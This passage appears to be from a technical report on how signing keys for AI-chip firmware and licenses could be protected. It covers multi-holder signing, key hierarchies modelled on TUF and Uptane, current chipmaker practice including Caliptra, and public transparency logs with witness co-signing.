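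Attackers don't choose holders at random, either. They can look for the three weakest, so the average risk across all five may be misleading.

### Whether the holders know what they are signing

The proofs treat a message as legitimate if enough honest holders have agreed to sign it. Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check each message before signing it, so that they don't sign whatever they are sent.

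Firmware is difficult for a holder to check before signing. The holder may see only a 48-byte hash, which reveals nothing about what the code does. To check the release, the holder would need engineers who can review the source code and a way to compile it into exactly the same file that the chipmaker wants signed. If the chipmaker keeps the source code to itself, the other holders can confirm little more than that the file came from the chipmaker. An employee who slips a backdoor into the code before the file reaches them could then get all five signatures from honest holders, whatever the value of k.

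## Key hierarchies that limit the damage of a theft

Requiring several holders to sign makes theft harder, and a key hierarchy limits what a thief can do if a theft still succeeds. The root key is at the top of the hierarchy, and its holders keep it offline and use it perhaps once a year. It signs only delegations, which are certificates that give narrow powers to working keys, and never signs firmware or licenses itself. For example, a delegation might allow one working key to sign licenses for one generation of chips in one region until June 30.

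The chip needs only the root public key in advance. When a license arrives, the chip checks the root's signature on the delegation, then checks that the delegation is current and covers both this chip and this type of message. Finally, it checks the license with the working key.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that existing update systems had little or no defense against a stolen key. The best-documented key hierarchy that limits the damage of a theft is based on their work.

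### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates. It divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and a threshold, which is the number of those keys that must sign.

- The root role signs a list of the keys and thresholds for all four roles, including its own.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files that clients may install. It can delegate some of the files to other keys.
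- The snapshot role signs the current version number of every targets list, which prevents an attacker from combining lists from different dates.
- The timestamp role frequently signs the hash of the latest snapshot, so that clients notice if someone is withholding updates.

Every signed list has an expiry date. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) is a plan for using TUF in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. It recommends that the root and targets lists expire after one year, and the timestamp and snapshot lists after one day. At least two people would have to sign the root list. The targets role would have two keys, both required, and the administrators would destroy them after a single use so that nobody could steal them later.

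A client starts with a trusted copy of the root list and checks any newer versions in order. Each new version must be signed by enough of the previous version's keys and enough of its own. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 must have two from the old keys and three from the new ones. The client then checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and the file itself, rejecting any list that has expired or is older than one it has already received.

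### What a thief gains at each level

Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2014), in *PEP 480*, a follow-up plan for PyPI, worked out which attacks become possible when a thief has enough keys to meet a role's threshold:

| Stolen keys | Install malicious files | Hide new updates | Combine lists from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until other lists expire | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
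| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until other lists expire | Until other lists expire |
| Targets, or one delegated key | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and one project's key | Yes, for that project | Until other lists expire | Until other lists expire |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until other lists expire | Until other lists expire |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A root thief can do everything because the root can name new keys for every other role.

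These distinctions matter little if the keys are kept in the same place. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp key must be online because it signs so often, while the snapshot key can stay offline. But *PEP 458* puts both online, together with the keys that sign packages, so that new packages are available immediately. Kuppusamy and colleagues see little benefit in using different keys there, because an attacker who broke into PyPI would presumably get them all. Such an attacker could sign malicious packages, and the framework's goals rule out relying on online keys for files that clients install. *PEP 480* would fix this by having developers sign their own packages, but it is still a draft.

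The offline root makes recovery possible. The administrators can revoke the online keys, compare every package with the last trustworthy snapshot and restore whatever the attacker changed.

TUF also assumes that users want the newest software. An AI chip's owner may not want it if the newest policy is stricter, and might even buy forged files from the thief and install them willingly. When a TUF client finds an expired list, it reports a problem and stops updating, but the software already installed keeps running. Expiry would make an unwilling owner follow a new rule only if the chip itself stopped or slowed down when the list expired.

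### Two repositories that must agree

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories, each with its own set of keys for the four roles. The Image repository contains the available software, and people update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated service that looks up a vehicle in a database and signs a list of what each of the vehicle's computers should install. Before installing a file, the vehicle's main computer checks that both repositories have signed the same size and hashes for it.

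A thief with the Director's keys can therefore send vehicles only files that the Image repository has signed. Uptane recommends that both repositories also sign a hardware identifier and a release counter, which prevent the thief from sending software to the wrong type of computer or reinstalling an old version. A thief with the Image repository's keys can sign malicious software, but vehicles won't install it unless the Director lists it too.

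For AI chips, a regulator could run the Image repository and the chipmaker the Director. The regulator would use offline keys to sign a list of approved firmware releases a few times a year, and the chipmaker would choose which approved release each chip gets. The chipmaker couldn't ship unapproved firmware, and the regulator couldn't install anything by itself. Either could block an update, including an urgent security fix. If they swapped roles, the regulator would have to run an online service with a database of every chip, which would be much more exposed to attack.

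Uptane isn't evidence that this division of power works, because the carmaker runs both repositories in Uptane's own examples. Where the rule that both parties must sign is stored would matter more for chips than for cars. A simple Uptane system can keep the rule in the vehicle's update software, but a chip would have to keep it somewhere that the chipmaker's signature alone can't change.

The other is partial verification. Uptane lets less powerful computers check only the Director's targets list, so the Director's signature is enough for them to accept an update. A chip that worked this way would accept updates signed by the chipmaker alone.

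In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) tested eight security properties of Uptane 2.1 against nine types of attacker, concentrating on computers that use partial verification. Their software found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body confirmed. The new vulnerabilities let attackers block updates or make vehicles install the wrong ones. Uptane had been a published standard for five years by then, so a new scheme for chips would probably contain design errors too.

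### Eight keys for 2 million chips

Suppose a chipmaker has sold 2 million chips, divided equally among four regions and two generations. If they all depend on one working key, its theft exposes all of them. Using a separate subkey for each combination of region and generation gives 4 × 2 = 8 subkeys, and reduces the number of chips exposed by the theft of one to 250,000.

If each key has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, using eight keys instead of one raises the chance of at least one theft from 5% to 34%. The average number of chips exposed per year stays at 100,000, but the chance that every chip is exposed falls from 5% to about 4 in 100 billion. However, if all eight keys are in one building, a single break-in could compromise them all, as with PyPI's online keys, and expose every chip.

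Dividing the chips by region is also questionable. If the factory burns the region into fuses, a smuggled chip will keep accepting signatures made with the key for the region it left. If a signed message can change the region, whoever signs that message can reassign chips to a region whose key has been stolen. A data center's chips are all in one region, so a thief who wants to free them may need only one or two keys.

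Dividing the chips by a hash of their ID numbers would work better against that thief. *PEP 458* sorts PyPI's files into 16,384 groups this way, although it does so to keep downloads small. With eight groups of chips, one stolen key would free only about 12,500 chips in a data center of 100,000. Regional keys make more sense if different governments are supposed to control them.

### Thirty-day delegations and the chip's clock

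If each delegation lasts 30 days and each renewal names a new key, a thief who copies a key can use it for at most 30 days, even if nobody notices the theft. If renewals kept the same key, an unnoticed thief could use it indefinitely, because the root holders would keep renewing it.

Expiry doesn't undo what the thief has already signed. The chip could refuse licenses that last longer than 30 days, so one signed on the key's last day would run out by day 60. Malicious firmware is harder to limit. If the chip checks the delegation only during installation, the firmware stays installed after the key expires. If the chip checks at every boot, the chipmaker has to re-sign its legitimate firmware every month, and a chip that misses the new signature won't start.

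All of this requires the chip to know the date. If it takes the date from the host computer, the owner can set the clock back and use a stolen key forever. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that a clock that is too far ahead makes a computer reject valid updates, while one that is too far behind lets an attacker replay old ones. Uptane requires a secure source of time but lets manufacturers choose it, and Lorch and colleagues point out that the standard assumes this source is secure. The Update Framework lists incorrect clocks as an open question.

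One solution is a time server that signs the current date together with a random number sent by the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old reply. But a thief with the time server's key could make expired delegations look current, so that key would need as much protection as the others.

A counter avoids the need for a date. The root holders number the delegations, and the chip rejects old ones just as it rejects old firmware. The owner can still withhold new delegations, so the chip could also count its own clock cycles, as in Petrie's licensing design, and require a higher-numbered delegation after a fixed amount of use. At two billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous running is about 5.2 × 10^15 cycles. The count has to survive a loss of power, or the owner could reset it by rebooting.

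A cycle count advances only while the chip is running, so a chip that runs half the time would accept a stolen key for 60 days instead of 30. A chip that has spent two years in a warehouse might accept a key stolen two years ago.

### Separate keys for firmware, licenses and policy

Delegations can also limit the type of message a key may sign. Separate keys for firmware, licenses and policy updates would turn the eight subkeys into 24.

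The main advantage of a key hierarchy is that each key can have protection suited to its use. License keys will probably be online, and so at the greatest risk. A thief with one could license up to 250,000 chips but couldn't change their firmware or rules. Policy keys can stay offline because rules rarely change. Firmware keys need the highest threshold because they can override the other two kinds, so the 60-day limit on forged licenses gives little protection if a firmware key is easier to steal than a license key.

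### The root and the cost of more keys

Dividing authority among several working keys does not protect against theft of the root key. The Update Framework recommends assuming that the thieves have installed malware on the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". It advises replacing the root keys outside the update system, which is especially difficult if the root key is fixed in a chip's fuses.

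The hierarchy doesn't restrict the root key's legitimate holder either. A chipmaker with the root key could create a new working key for all 2 million chips at any time, or stop renewing a regulator's key.

More keys also mean more chances for mistakes. Renewing 24 keys every 30 days takes about 292 renewals a year. If one renewal in a thousand goes wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 25%, and each failure could leave 250,000 chips without a valid delegation. The renewals would also require frequent use of the root key. The root holders could delegate the renewals to an intermediate key, but a thief with that key could authorize new working keys for all 2 million chips until the root holders replaced it.

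Even the possible exposure of keys has caused trouble in real deployments. In April 2014, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL raised concerns about the signing keys of the servers that coordinate the Tor anonymity network. In *Implications of openssl bug on directory authorities*, Mathewson (2014), who co-wrote the 2010 paper on key compromise, suggested that Tor blacklist the old keys in its code and "design a better key revocation mechanism for the next time".

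Foundries.io, which provides TUF-based updates for connected devices, generates each customer's first root key and stores it online on its own servers. According to its guide, *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, customers must take the root key offline themselves by rotating it. The company used to email customers their keys. Torizon's *Hardening the software supply chain with a Yubikey* describes the obstacles an intern at Toradex, which offers an Uptane service, met when moving a repository's keys from the company's custody to offline storage, despite having worked on TUF and Uptane at a university lab.

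PyPI's plan has also faced criticism that it addresses the wrong problem. In a discussion of *PEP 458*, a member of Python's security response team wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's data in a way that TUF would detect, but people uploaded malicious packages with legitimate metadata every day. A key hierarchy for chips would also fail to detect malicious firmware with legitimate metadata.

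The Python community accepted the plan in February 2020, and the Python Software Foundation live-streamed a key-signing ceremony that October, according to The Update Framework's project history. EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) reports that PyPI still wasn't using TUF in production in July 2024. The plan also recommends letting users turn off verification if something unexpected prevents them from installing software. A governance scheme couldn't give chip owners that option without making its rules voluntary, so its operators would have to fix every failed renewal, and the affected chips would go without renewal until they did.

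## How chipmakers sign firmware today

Chipmakers routinely sign firmware, but only part of the process is public. Standards describe how a company should handle a signing key, and technical documents describe what a chip checks when it starts.

### From source code to signed release

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by staff at NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the usual process. It distinguishes the developer, who writes and builds the code, from the signer, who controls the key, and the verifier, which here is the chip. For firmware, one organization typically controls all three.

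A release goes through roughly these steps:

1. Developers record their changes in a version control system, where colleagues can review them.
2. A build system compiles the source code into a firmware image.
3. A development signing system signs trial versions with test keys, so that engineers can run them on test hardware.
4. When the code is ready to ship, the developers ask for a production signature. The signing system checks their identities and whether they may submit code for that product.
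5. One or more approvers examine the code under the company's policy and attach their approval.
6. The signing system checks the code, approvals and version information, then has the production key sign the release. The key is usually in an HSM.
7. The company publishes the signed image and keeps a log of the signature. It also needs to archive the source code and build tools, or it may be unable to show later what it signed.

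People and ordinary computers make all the important decisions about a release before it reaches the HSM. Cooper and colleagues therefore list the signing of malicious code as a separate threat from key theft. An insider, an intruder in the build system or a simple mistake could cause it.

Outside parties already sign some other kinds of code. Hardware companies often submit their drivers to the maker of the operating system, which signs them with its own key. App stores likewise hold the keys that sign other companies' apps. A regulator that signed a chipmaker's firmware would have a similar role, but operating system makers and app stores control the platform and can see most of what they need to test. A regulator would depend on the chipmaker for access to the platform and to what it needed to test.

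### What the standards require

The white paper, which is not binding, advises companies to isolate the signing system from other networks, keep keys in an HSM if possible, and protect logs so that an intruder can't overwrite past entries. It also advises them to have different people administer the system and submit code, and to consider requiring two people to approve each release.

It also advises against permanently fixing which public keys a device trusts. A key hash in a chip's fuses cannot be changed, although the chip can have spare keys.

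Revision 5 of NIST's general *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) advises using a private signing key for at most one to three years. Data-center chips can easily stay in use longer, so a chipmaker that follows this guidance needs chips that accept several keys. A sixth revision (Barker and Barker, 2025), which adds the new post-quantum algorithms, was still listed as a draft on NIST's *Key Management* page in spring 2026.

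The strictest rules on custody come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of software companies and certificate authorities (companies that check applicants' identities and issue them certificates). Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026), last updated in June as version 3.11.0, requires companies that get these certificates to keep their private keys in certified hardware. If a signing service holds the key for them, the hardware must meet a higher standard and the service must authenticate everyone who requests a signature. Certificates issued since March 1, 2026 can last no more than 460 days, down from 39 months.

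A certificate authority has to meet stricter rules when it generates its own root key. Several people must follow a written script, and none of them may have full knowledge of the key. Either a qualified auditor watches or the authority records the whole event on video, and the auditor then reports whether the authority followed its procedure.

The Forum's rules don't apply to the key that a chip's boot ROM trusts. They cover certificates that operating systems and other software accept from public certificate authorities, while a chipmaker puts its own key into its own chip. A company could therefore have to follow the rules when signing a driver but not when signing the firmware underneath it.

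The US government's main requirements for firmware signatures concern which algorithm is used. The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is the NSA's list of quantum-resistant algorithms for national security systems, which include most Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) allows firmware to be signed with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, or with either of two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS. The NSA treats firmware as urgent because chips often can't change the algorithm they use to check it.

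The firmware schedule, as quoted in Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024), was to prefer these algorithms by 2025 where available and use nothing else by 2030. General deadlines also apply, unless the NSA makes an exception:

- From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must comply.
- By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms.
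- By the end of 2031, the new algorithms become mandatory.

In March, NSA official Stern (2026) repeated this timetable in the presentation *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*. Stern added that the agency would rewrite all its product security profiles by the end of the year, and that every profile would require quantum-resistant updates.

The NSA lists threshold signatures among the techniques with no generally approved solution, so an agency would have to consult the NSA before relying on a split signing key. Using several separate ML-DSA signatures instead should avoid that problem.

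Second, an LMS private key is a collection of one-time keys, and signing twice with the same one can let an attacker forge signatures. Two HSMs with copies of an LMS key could accidentally sign with the same one-time key. Entrust, an HSM maker, notes that customers usually install HSMs in pairs and back up their keys. It also says the NSA had agreed to look at how to allow key exports safely. Holders in different countries would be better off with separate LMS keys than with copies of one.

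### Nvidia, AMD and Intel

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs start up through the same chain of Nvidia-signed firmware as the H100, according to the Linux kernel documentation. On the earlier Ampere generation, the driver had to coordinate several processors and stages of code to reach the same point. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

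The RSA signatures that the kernel documentation describes are not on the CNSA 2.0 list.

There is also public evidence that Nvidia blocks old firmware in practice. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use Nvidia's confidential-computing features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later on Hopper server boards can't go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

Nvidia publishes more about keys for some of its other products. Its BlueField network processors have a hash of the public key in their fuses, and Nvidia ships them with firmware it has signed. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* guide for Jetson Thor, a computer for robots and other machines, describes a fused hash that covers 16 public keys. Any of the 16 private keys can sign startup code, and the first 15 can be revoked. Nvidia also gives companies that build Jetson into products the tools to fuse keys and sign code themselves,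 so it can make chips that accept someone else's key.

The Intel and AMD processors that host the accelerators in many AI servers can contain the server manufacturer's key as well as the chipmaker's. With Intel's Boot Guard, the manufacturer fuses a hash of its key into the hardware, and code signed by Intel checks the server's startup firmware against that key. AMD's Platform Secure Boot works similarly and can tie a processor to one manufacturer's servers. The server manufacturer decides which startup firmware is acceptable, but Intel or AMD signs the code that enforces the decision. A regulator whose key was checked by a chipmaker's firmware would also depend on the chipmaker to enforce its decisions.

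### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs, network cards and storage devices. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, and the CHIPS Alliance now hosts its code. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to version 2.0 of the specification. The circuit takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter.

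Caliptra's most important feature for custody is that two parties sign the firmware. The vendor, which makes the chip, confirms that the firmware is genuine. The owner, such as a cloud company, approves it for use on its own machines. CHIPS Alliance (2025) gives the two signatures equal weight, so neither party can install new firmware alone.

CHIPS Alliance's boot ROM specification, *Caliptra*, version 2.1, describes how a chip checks signed firmware. Each firmware package comes with lists of hashes of the vendor's public keys. The ROM hashes these lists and compares the result with a value stored in the chip's fuses. If they match, it checks that the vendor hasn't revoked the keys used for this release. The package also contains two signatures each from the vendor and the owner, one using an elliptic curve and the other using ML-DSA or LMS. All four signatures cover a short header, which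 a chain of hashes links to the firmware.

These are the main fuse fields that control signing:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor key hash | 384 | Fixes the lists of vendor keys |
| Elliptic-curve revocation | 4 | Revokes any of 4 keys |
| ML-DSA revocation | 4 | Revokes any of 4 keys |
| LMS revocation | 32 | Revokes any of 32 keys |
| Post-quantum key type | 2 | Selects ML-DSA or LMS |
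| Firmware security version | 128 | Blocks older firmware |
| Anti-rollback disable | 1 | Turns off the version check |

A single hash can commit the chip to as many as 36 keys. The version number can increase at most 128 times because each increase must set at least one more fuse.

Each LMS key can also make only a limited number of signatures. A signature includes a 360-byte path of 24-byte hashes, so the key's hash tree has 15 levels and 2^15 = 32,768 one-time keys. That is plenty for firmware releases, but at the 23,000 signatures a second in Petrie's off-switch estimate, a license signer would use up one LMS key in about a second and a half and all 32 in less than a minute.

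The owner's key has weaker protection than the vendor's. CHIPS Alliance listed the hash of the owner's key among the fuses in version 1.1, but version 2.1 puts it in a register. A register loses its contents when the power goes off, so other parts of the chip have to supply the hash again. Using a register makes it easier to change the key when someone sells the chip. But if a regulator took the owner's place as second signer, it would want its key hash in a fuse, next to the vendor's, because whoever controlled the code that fills the register could replace the regulator's key.

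Caliptra also partly solves the problem of signing firmware without knowing what it does. Its source code is public, companies are supposed to use it unmodified under the specification, and each image identifies the source version that produced it. If the build process produces identical files each time, a second signer could compile that version and compare the result with the image. This wouldn't help with the chipmaker's own firmware, which performs most firmware tasks on a GPU. In the simpler of its two configurations, Caliptra only measures and reports what the rest of the chip is running, and other components authenticate updates.

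Which AI chips use Caliptra is less clear. In July 2025 the specification described it as a "committed intercept", meaning a planned inclusion, for AMD's server chips and for chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds. Google and Microsoft both design AI accelerators, but the statement doesn't name any products. Nvidia contributes to Caliptra but isn't on that list, and the boot process documented for Hopper and Blackwell uses Nvidia's own security processor.

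### Debug and test keys

Engineers need to run unfinished firmware many times a day, so test keys are protected much less strictly than production keys. This is safe only if chips sold to customers reject firmware signed with test keys. Cooper and colleagues recommend a separate signing system for development, with keys that don't lead back to the same root as the production keys. Manufacturers have sometimes shipped devices that trusted a test key.

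Unlike a firmware key, a debug key gives access to the chip's internals. Chipmakers need this access to diagnose failed chips, but at its highest level it can let someone read secrets or interfere with running code without signing any firmware. A custody scheme that covered only the firmware key would leave the debug key unprotected.

Caliptra controls access differently in the factory and on finished chips. In the factory, an engineer supplies a 256-bit secret, and the chip compares the secret's hash with one stored in its fuses. A finished chip answers a request for one of eight levels of access with its identity and a random number, and the requester must then send an authorization token.

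Attestation could reveal that someone has used debug access. NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed Caliptra partly to check that certificates a chip creates in debug mode don't lead back to the vendor's signature. Someone checking the chip remotely would then see that it wasn't in a normal state. On Nvidia's GPUs, confidential-computing mode disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging port.

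### What chipmakers don't publish

Nvidia's white paper and the kernel documentation explain what a GPU will accept, but not how many people are needed to trigger a production signature. It might take five executives acting together, or one engineer with access to an automated release system. The GPU would accept the signature either way. Knowing how many HSMs a company has wouldn't answer the question, since dozens of them could all take signing requests from one server.

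The same documents don't identify the countries where the HSMs are. Their location matters because a government can seize equipment or give orders to staff within its borders. A backup in a second country would protect against the loss of the first site, but a second government could then seize the backup.

They don't mention outside audits of the signing process either, though such audits may exist under confidentiality agreements with large customers. The public reviews mostly cover products. For example, NCC Group's listed goals for its Caliptra review concern the design and code. Each vendor that uses Caliptra still has to guard its own signing keys.

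The NSA expects testing under its security profiles to cover whether a commercial vendor's product verifies signatures correctly, but not how the vendor creates them. It requires validated signing hardware when the signer is a national security system, and acknowledges that other signers may not be subject to CNSA 2.0. A chipmaker could therefore sell a compliant GPU to the Defense Department without any outsider having inspected where it keeps its signing key.

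## Public logs of signed firmware

Quorums and key hierarchies make a signing key harder to misuse. If someone misuses it anyway, the only record of the signature may be in the chipmaker's files, which an intruder could have altered. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signed releases. If chips reject any firmware that isn't in the log, someone who steals the key has to add a public record of their firmware before chips will run it.

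*Firmware Transparency* (2025), a demonstration from Google, simulates such an attack on an emulated device. The attacker overwrites the firmware, and the device won't start because the hash is wrong. Correcting the hash invalidates the signature. The attacker then steals the vendor's key and signs the malicious firmware, which would be enough to defeat ordinary secure boot. This device still won't start, because the attacker can't prove that the firmware is in the log. The attacker's only remaining option is to submit the firmware to the log, where a monitoring program detects the new entry. The program identifies the malware by searching for the text "H4x0r3d". A real attacker would leave that text out, but the vendor would still see a release it hadn't made.

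### A Merkle tree by hand

A chip checks a short proof that a release is in the log, since it can't download the whole log. The proof relies on a Merkle tree, in which each hash combines the two hashes below it.

Real logs typically use SHA-256. For an example small enough to do by hand, let the hash of two numbers x and y be 3x + 5y + 7 (mod 97), and suppose the log has four releases with hashes 12, 45, 30 and 70:

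```
          39
        /    \
      74      59
     /  \    /  \
   12   45  30   70
```

The first pair gives 3×12 + 5×45 + 7 = 268, which is 74 modulo 97. The second pair gives 59, and combining 74 with 59 gives the root, 39. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed statement called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. For the release with hash 30, the proof is the numbers 70 and 74. The chip hashes the firmware and gets 30, combines that with 70 to get 59, then combines 74 with 59 to get 39, which matches the checkpoint. Firmware with a hash of 31 would produce 54 instead, and the chip would reject it. Cheating is easy with this toy formula, but not with SHA-256.

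A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the operator adds two releases with hashes 18 and 53, which combine to give 35. The new root combines 39 with 35 and equals 8. Anyone who kept the old root needs only the number 35 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, no proof would connect the old root to the new one. (The proof needs more hashes when the old entries don't fill a complete branch.)

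Doubling the number of entries in a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. With a million entries, a proof takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A chipmaker that published ten releases a week would have 5,200 entries after ten years, and its proofs would take 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could show the target's chips a version of the log that includes the malicious firmware and show everyone else a version that omits it. Both versions would have valid proofs and signatures. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* calls a log without protection against such split views "just a complicated signature algorithm".

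The usual protection is to have independent witnesses co-sign each checkpoint. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof. If the operator keeps two versions of the log, an honest witness can sign only one of them once they diverge. Witnessing takes very little computing power, so volunteers can run witnesses for free.

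The chip and the people monitoring the log must rely on overlapping sets of witnesses. With n witnesses, if the chip requires c signatures and the monitors require m, a split view needs at least c + m − n witnesses to sign both versions. Valsorda gives the example of a client that accepts any 3 of 10 witnesses, so monitors need signatures from at least 8. The two sets may then share only one witness, and one dishonest witness could be enough to create a split view. If chips and monitors both required 7 of 10, a split view would take four dishonest witnesses, and updates could continue with three offline.

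Fully independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world are running 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built for witnessing. But Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, so all 15 rely on that team's reputation. In April 2026 the team was still preparing its production witness.

### Logs in use in 2026

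Certificate Transparency records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. It was a response to a 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, where hackers used the company's keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs. These timestamps are weaker than inclusion proofs because the browser has to trust that the logs added the certificate.

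The system is moving to a cheaper type of log, which costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs only the new type. Most other large authorities still depend on logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a post from April 2026.

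Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, records signatures in a log called Rekor. It released a redesigned Rekor in October 2025 and enabled witnessing a month later. Nvidia has used Sigstore to sign AI models in its online catalog since July 2025, so it already has some experience with public logs. The tools for monitoring Rekor are less mature than the log itself. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to get a Rekor monitor ready for production.

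Google's log for its Pixel phones covers the system software of the Pixel 6 and later models. The *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how owners can check a phone by connecting it to a computer and running a verification program, though few are likely to do so. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes the extension of logging to the company's Android apps released after May 1, 2026, and to system modules that it updates separately.

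Apple makes the check automatic for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its devices. 9to5Mac quotes the company's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also commits to publishing each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a release could be in use for almost three months before outsiders can inspect it.

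Server and accelerator firmware has less coverage. Microsoft runs a public signing log for four of its cloud services, including one that manages customers' HSMs. Microsoft mentions firmware as a possible use but lists no firmware products. The Linux Vendor Firmware Service distributes updates from 140 vendors and has a log that witnesses have monitored, but Hughes (2025), in *Firmware Update Management with LVFS & fwupd*, notes that the service carries "very few updates for servers". Nvidia has a public service that lists the expected measurements of its GPU, switch and network firmware, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. A signed list like this is useful for attestation, but a signature alone doesn't stop a company from giving one customer a different answer or deleting an entry later. Preventing that would require an append-only tree and witnesses.

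### Eighteen months in a public log

The best-documented recent case involves Cloudflare, a network company that should have been unusually good at watching for unauthorized certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare internet address, without the company's permission. Someone with one of the private keys could have impersonated Cloudflare's service for looking up website addresses, but only to users whose software trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept.

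All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these until outsiders reported them in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three reasons. The alert system didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses, it filtered too little for staff to keep up with the alerts, and the company had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. Staff also mishandled the first two reports. Three of the certificates were still valid when Cloudflare began to investigate.

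Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of malicious use. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that could have accepted the certificates doesn't require logging. Fina could have left them out of the logs without anyone knowing.

A chipmaker would have an easier job than Cloudflare because it could compare a few new entries a week with its own list of releases. But it can't be the only monitor, since it might be misusing the key itself. Cloud companies, regulators and foreign governments would also have reasons to monitor the log.

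There is less evidence that firmware logs catch attacks. Neither Google nor Microsoft cites a malicious release found through the logs described above. Logging may have deterred attackers, or there may have been no malicious releases to find.

### A chip that accepts only logged updates

For an AI chip, each update could arrive with a manifest stating its version and hash, an inclusion proof and a co-signed checkpoint. Before installing the update, the chip would:

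1. verify the required signatures on the manifest
2. hash the firmware and compare the result with the manifest
3. use the inclusion proof to calculate the root from the manifest's hash
4. verify the log operator's signature on that root, along with those of at least seven of ten witnesses
5. compare the version with its anti-rollback counter.

A policy update would go through the same steps. The log operator's and witnesses' signatures plus a 13-hash proof would add less than a kilobyte with Ed25519, or about 27 KB with ML-DSA.

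The ArmoredWitness already works much like this. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, the device checks for proof that the firmware was logged when it installs an update and again whenever it starts, although the listed checks don't include witness signatures.

None of the steps requires a network connection, so the operator of an air-gapped chip could download the files elsewhere and carry them over on a drive. The chip couldn't check whether a newer release existed or whether someone had since found a problem with this one. But it could store the last checkpoint it accepted and require a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the next. An attacker who had got the chip to accept a false version of the log would then have to keep supplying false updates forever, because the chip would reject the next genuine one.

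Logging alone also gives no time for review. A thief could log malicious firmware and install it a minute later. To enforce a seven-day wait, the chip could require two checkpoints containing the release, with witness timestamps at least seven days apart. It wouldn't need a clock, since it would only compare the timestamps. The wait would delay urgent security fixes, and it would help only if someone could block a bad release in the meantime. An inclusion proof can't show that nobody has objected, so the chip would need another kind of proof. *Firmware Transparency* outlines one, a verifiable map that collects comments on each release.

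Like a regulator's key, the rule and the public keys of the log and witnesses need to be stored where the chipmaker can't change them alone. But the keys can't practically be permanent, because a chip may outlast the log. Let's Encrypt, for example, has retired logs. A reasonable compromise would be to let the chip accept new witnesses only if the change is in the old log and enough of the old witnesses have co-signed it. Witnesses would then have a collective veto over updates, so they should be in several countries.

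Nvidia's current GPUs can't enforce this rule securely. Their early startup checks verify only Nvidia's signature, so an owner with unlogged but validly signed firmware could still load it. Customers could follow Apple's approach and refuse to send data to GPUs whose attestation reports don't match the log. That would protect customers from a dishonest data center, but it wouldn't stop an owner from using unlogged firmware for its own work.

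### What a log entry doesn't reveal

Witnesses check only that new entries have been added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones, so they would co-sign an entry for malicious firmware like any other. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* similarly says that a log doesn't guarantee "anyone actually inspected the software".

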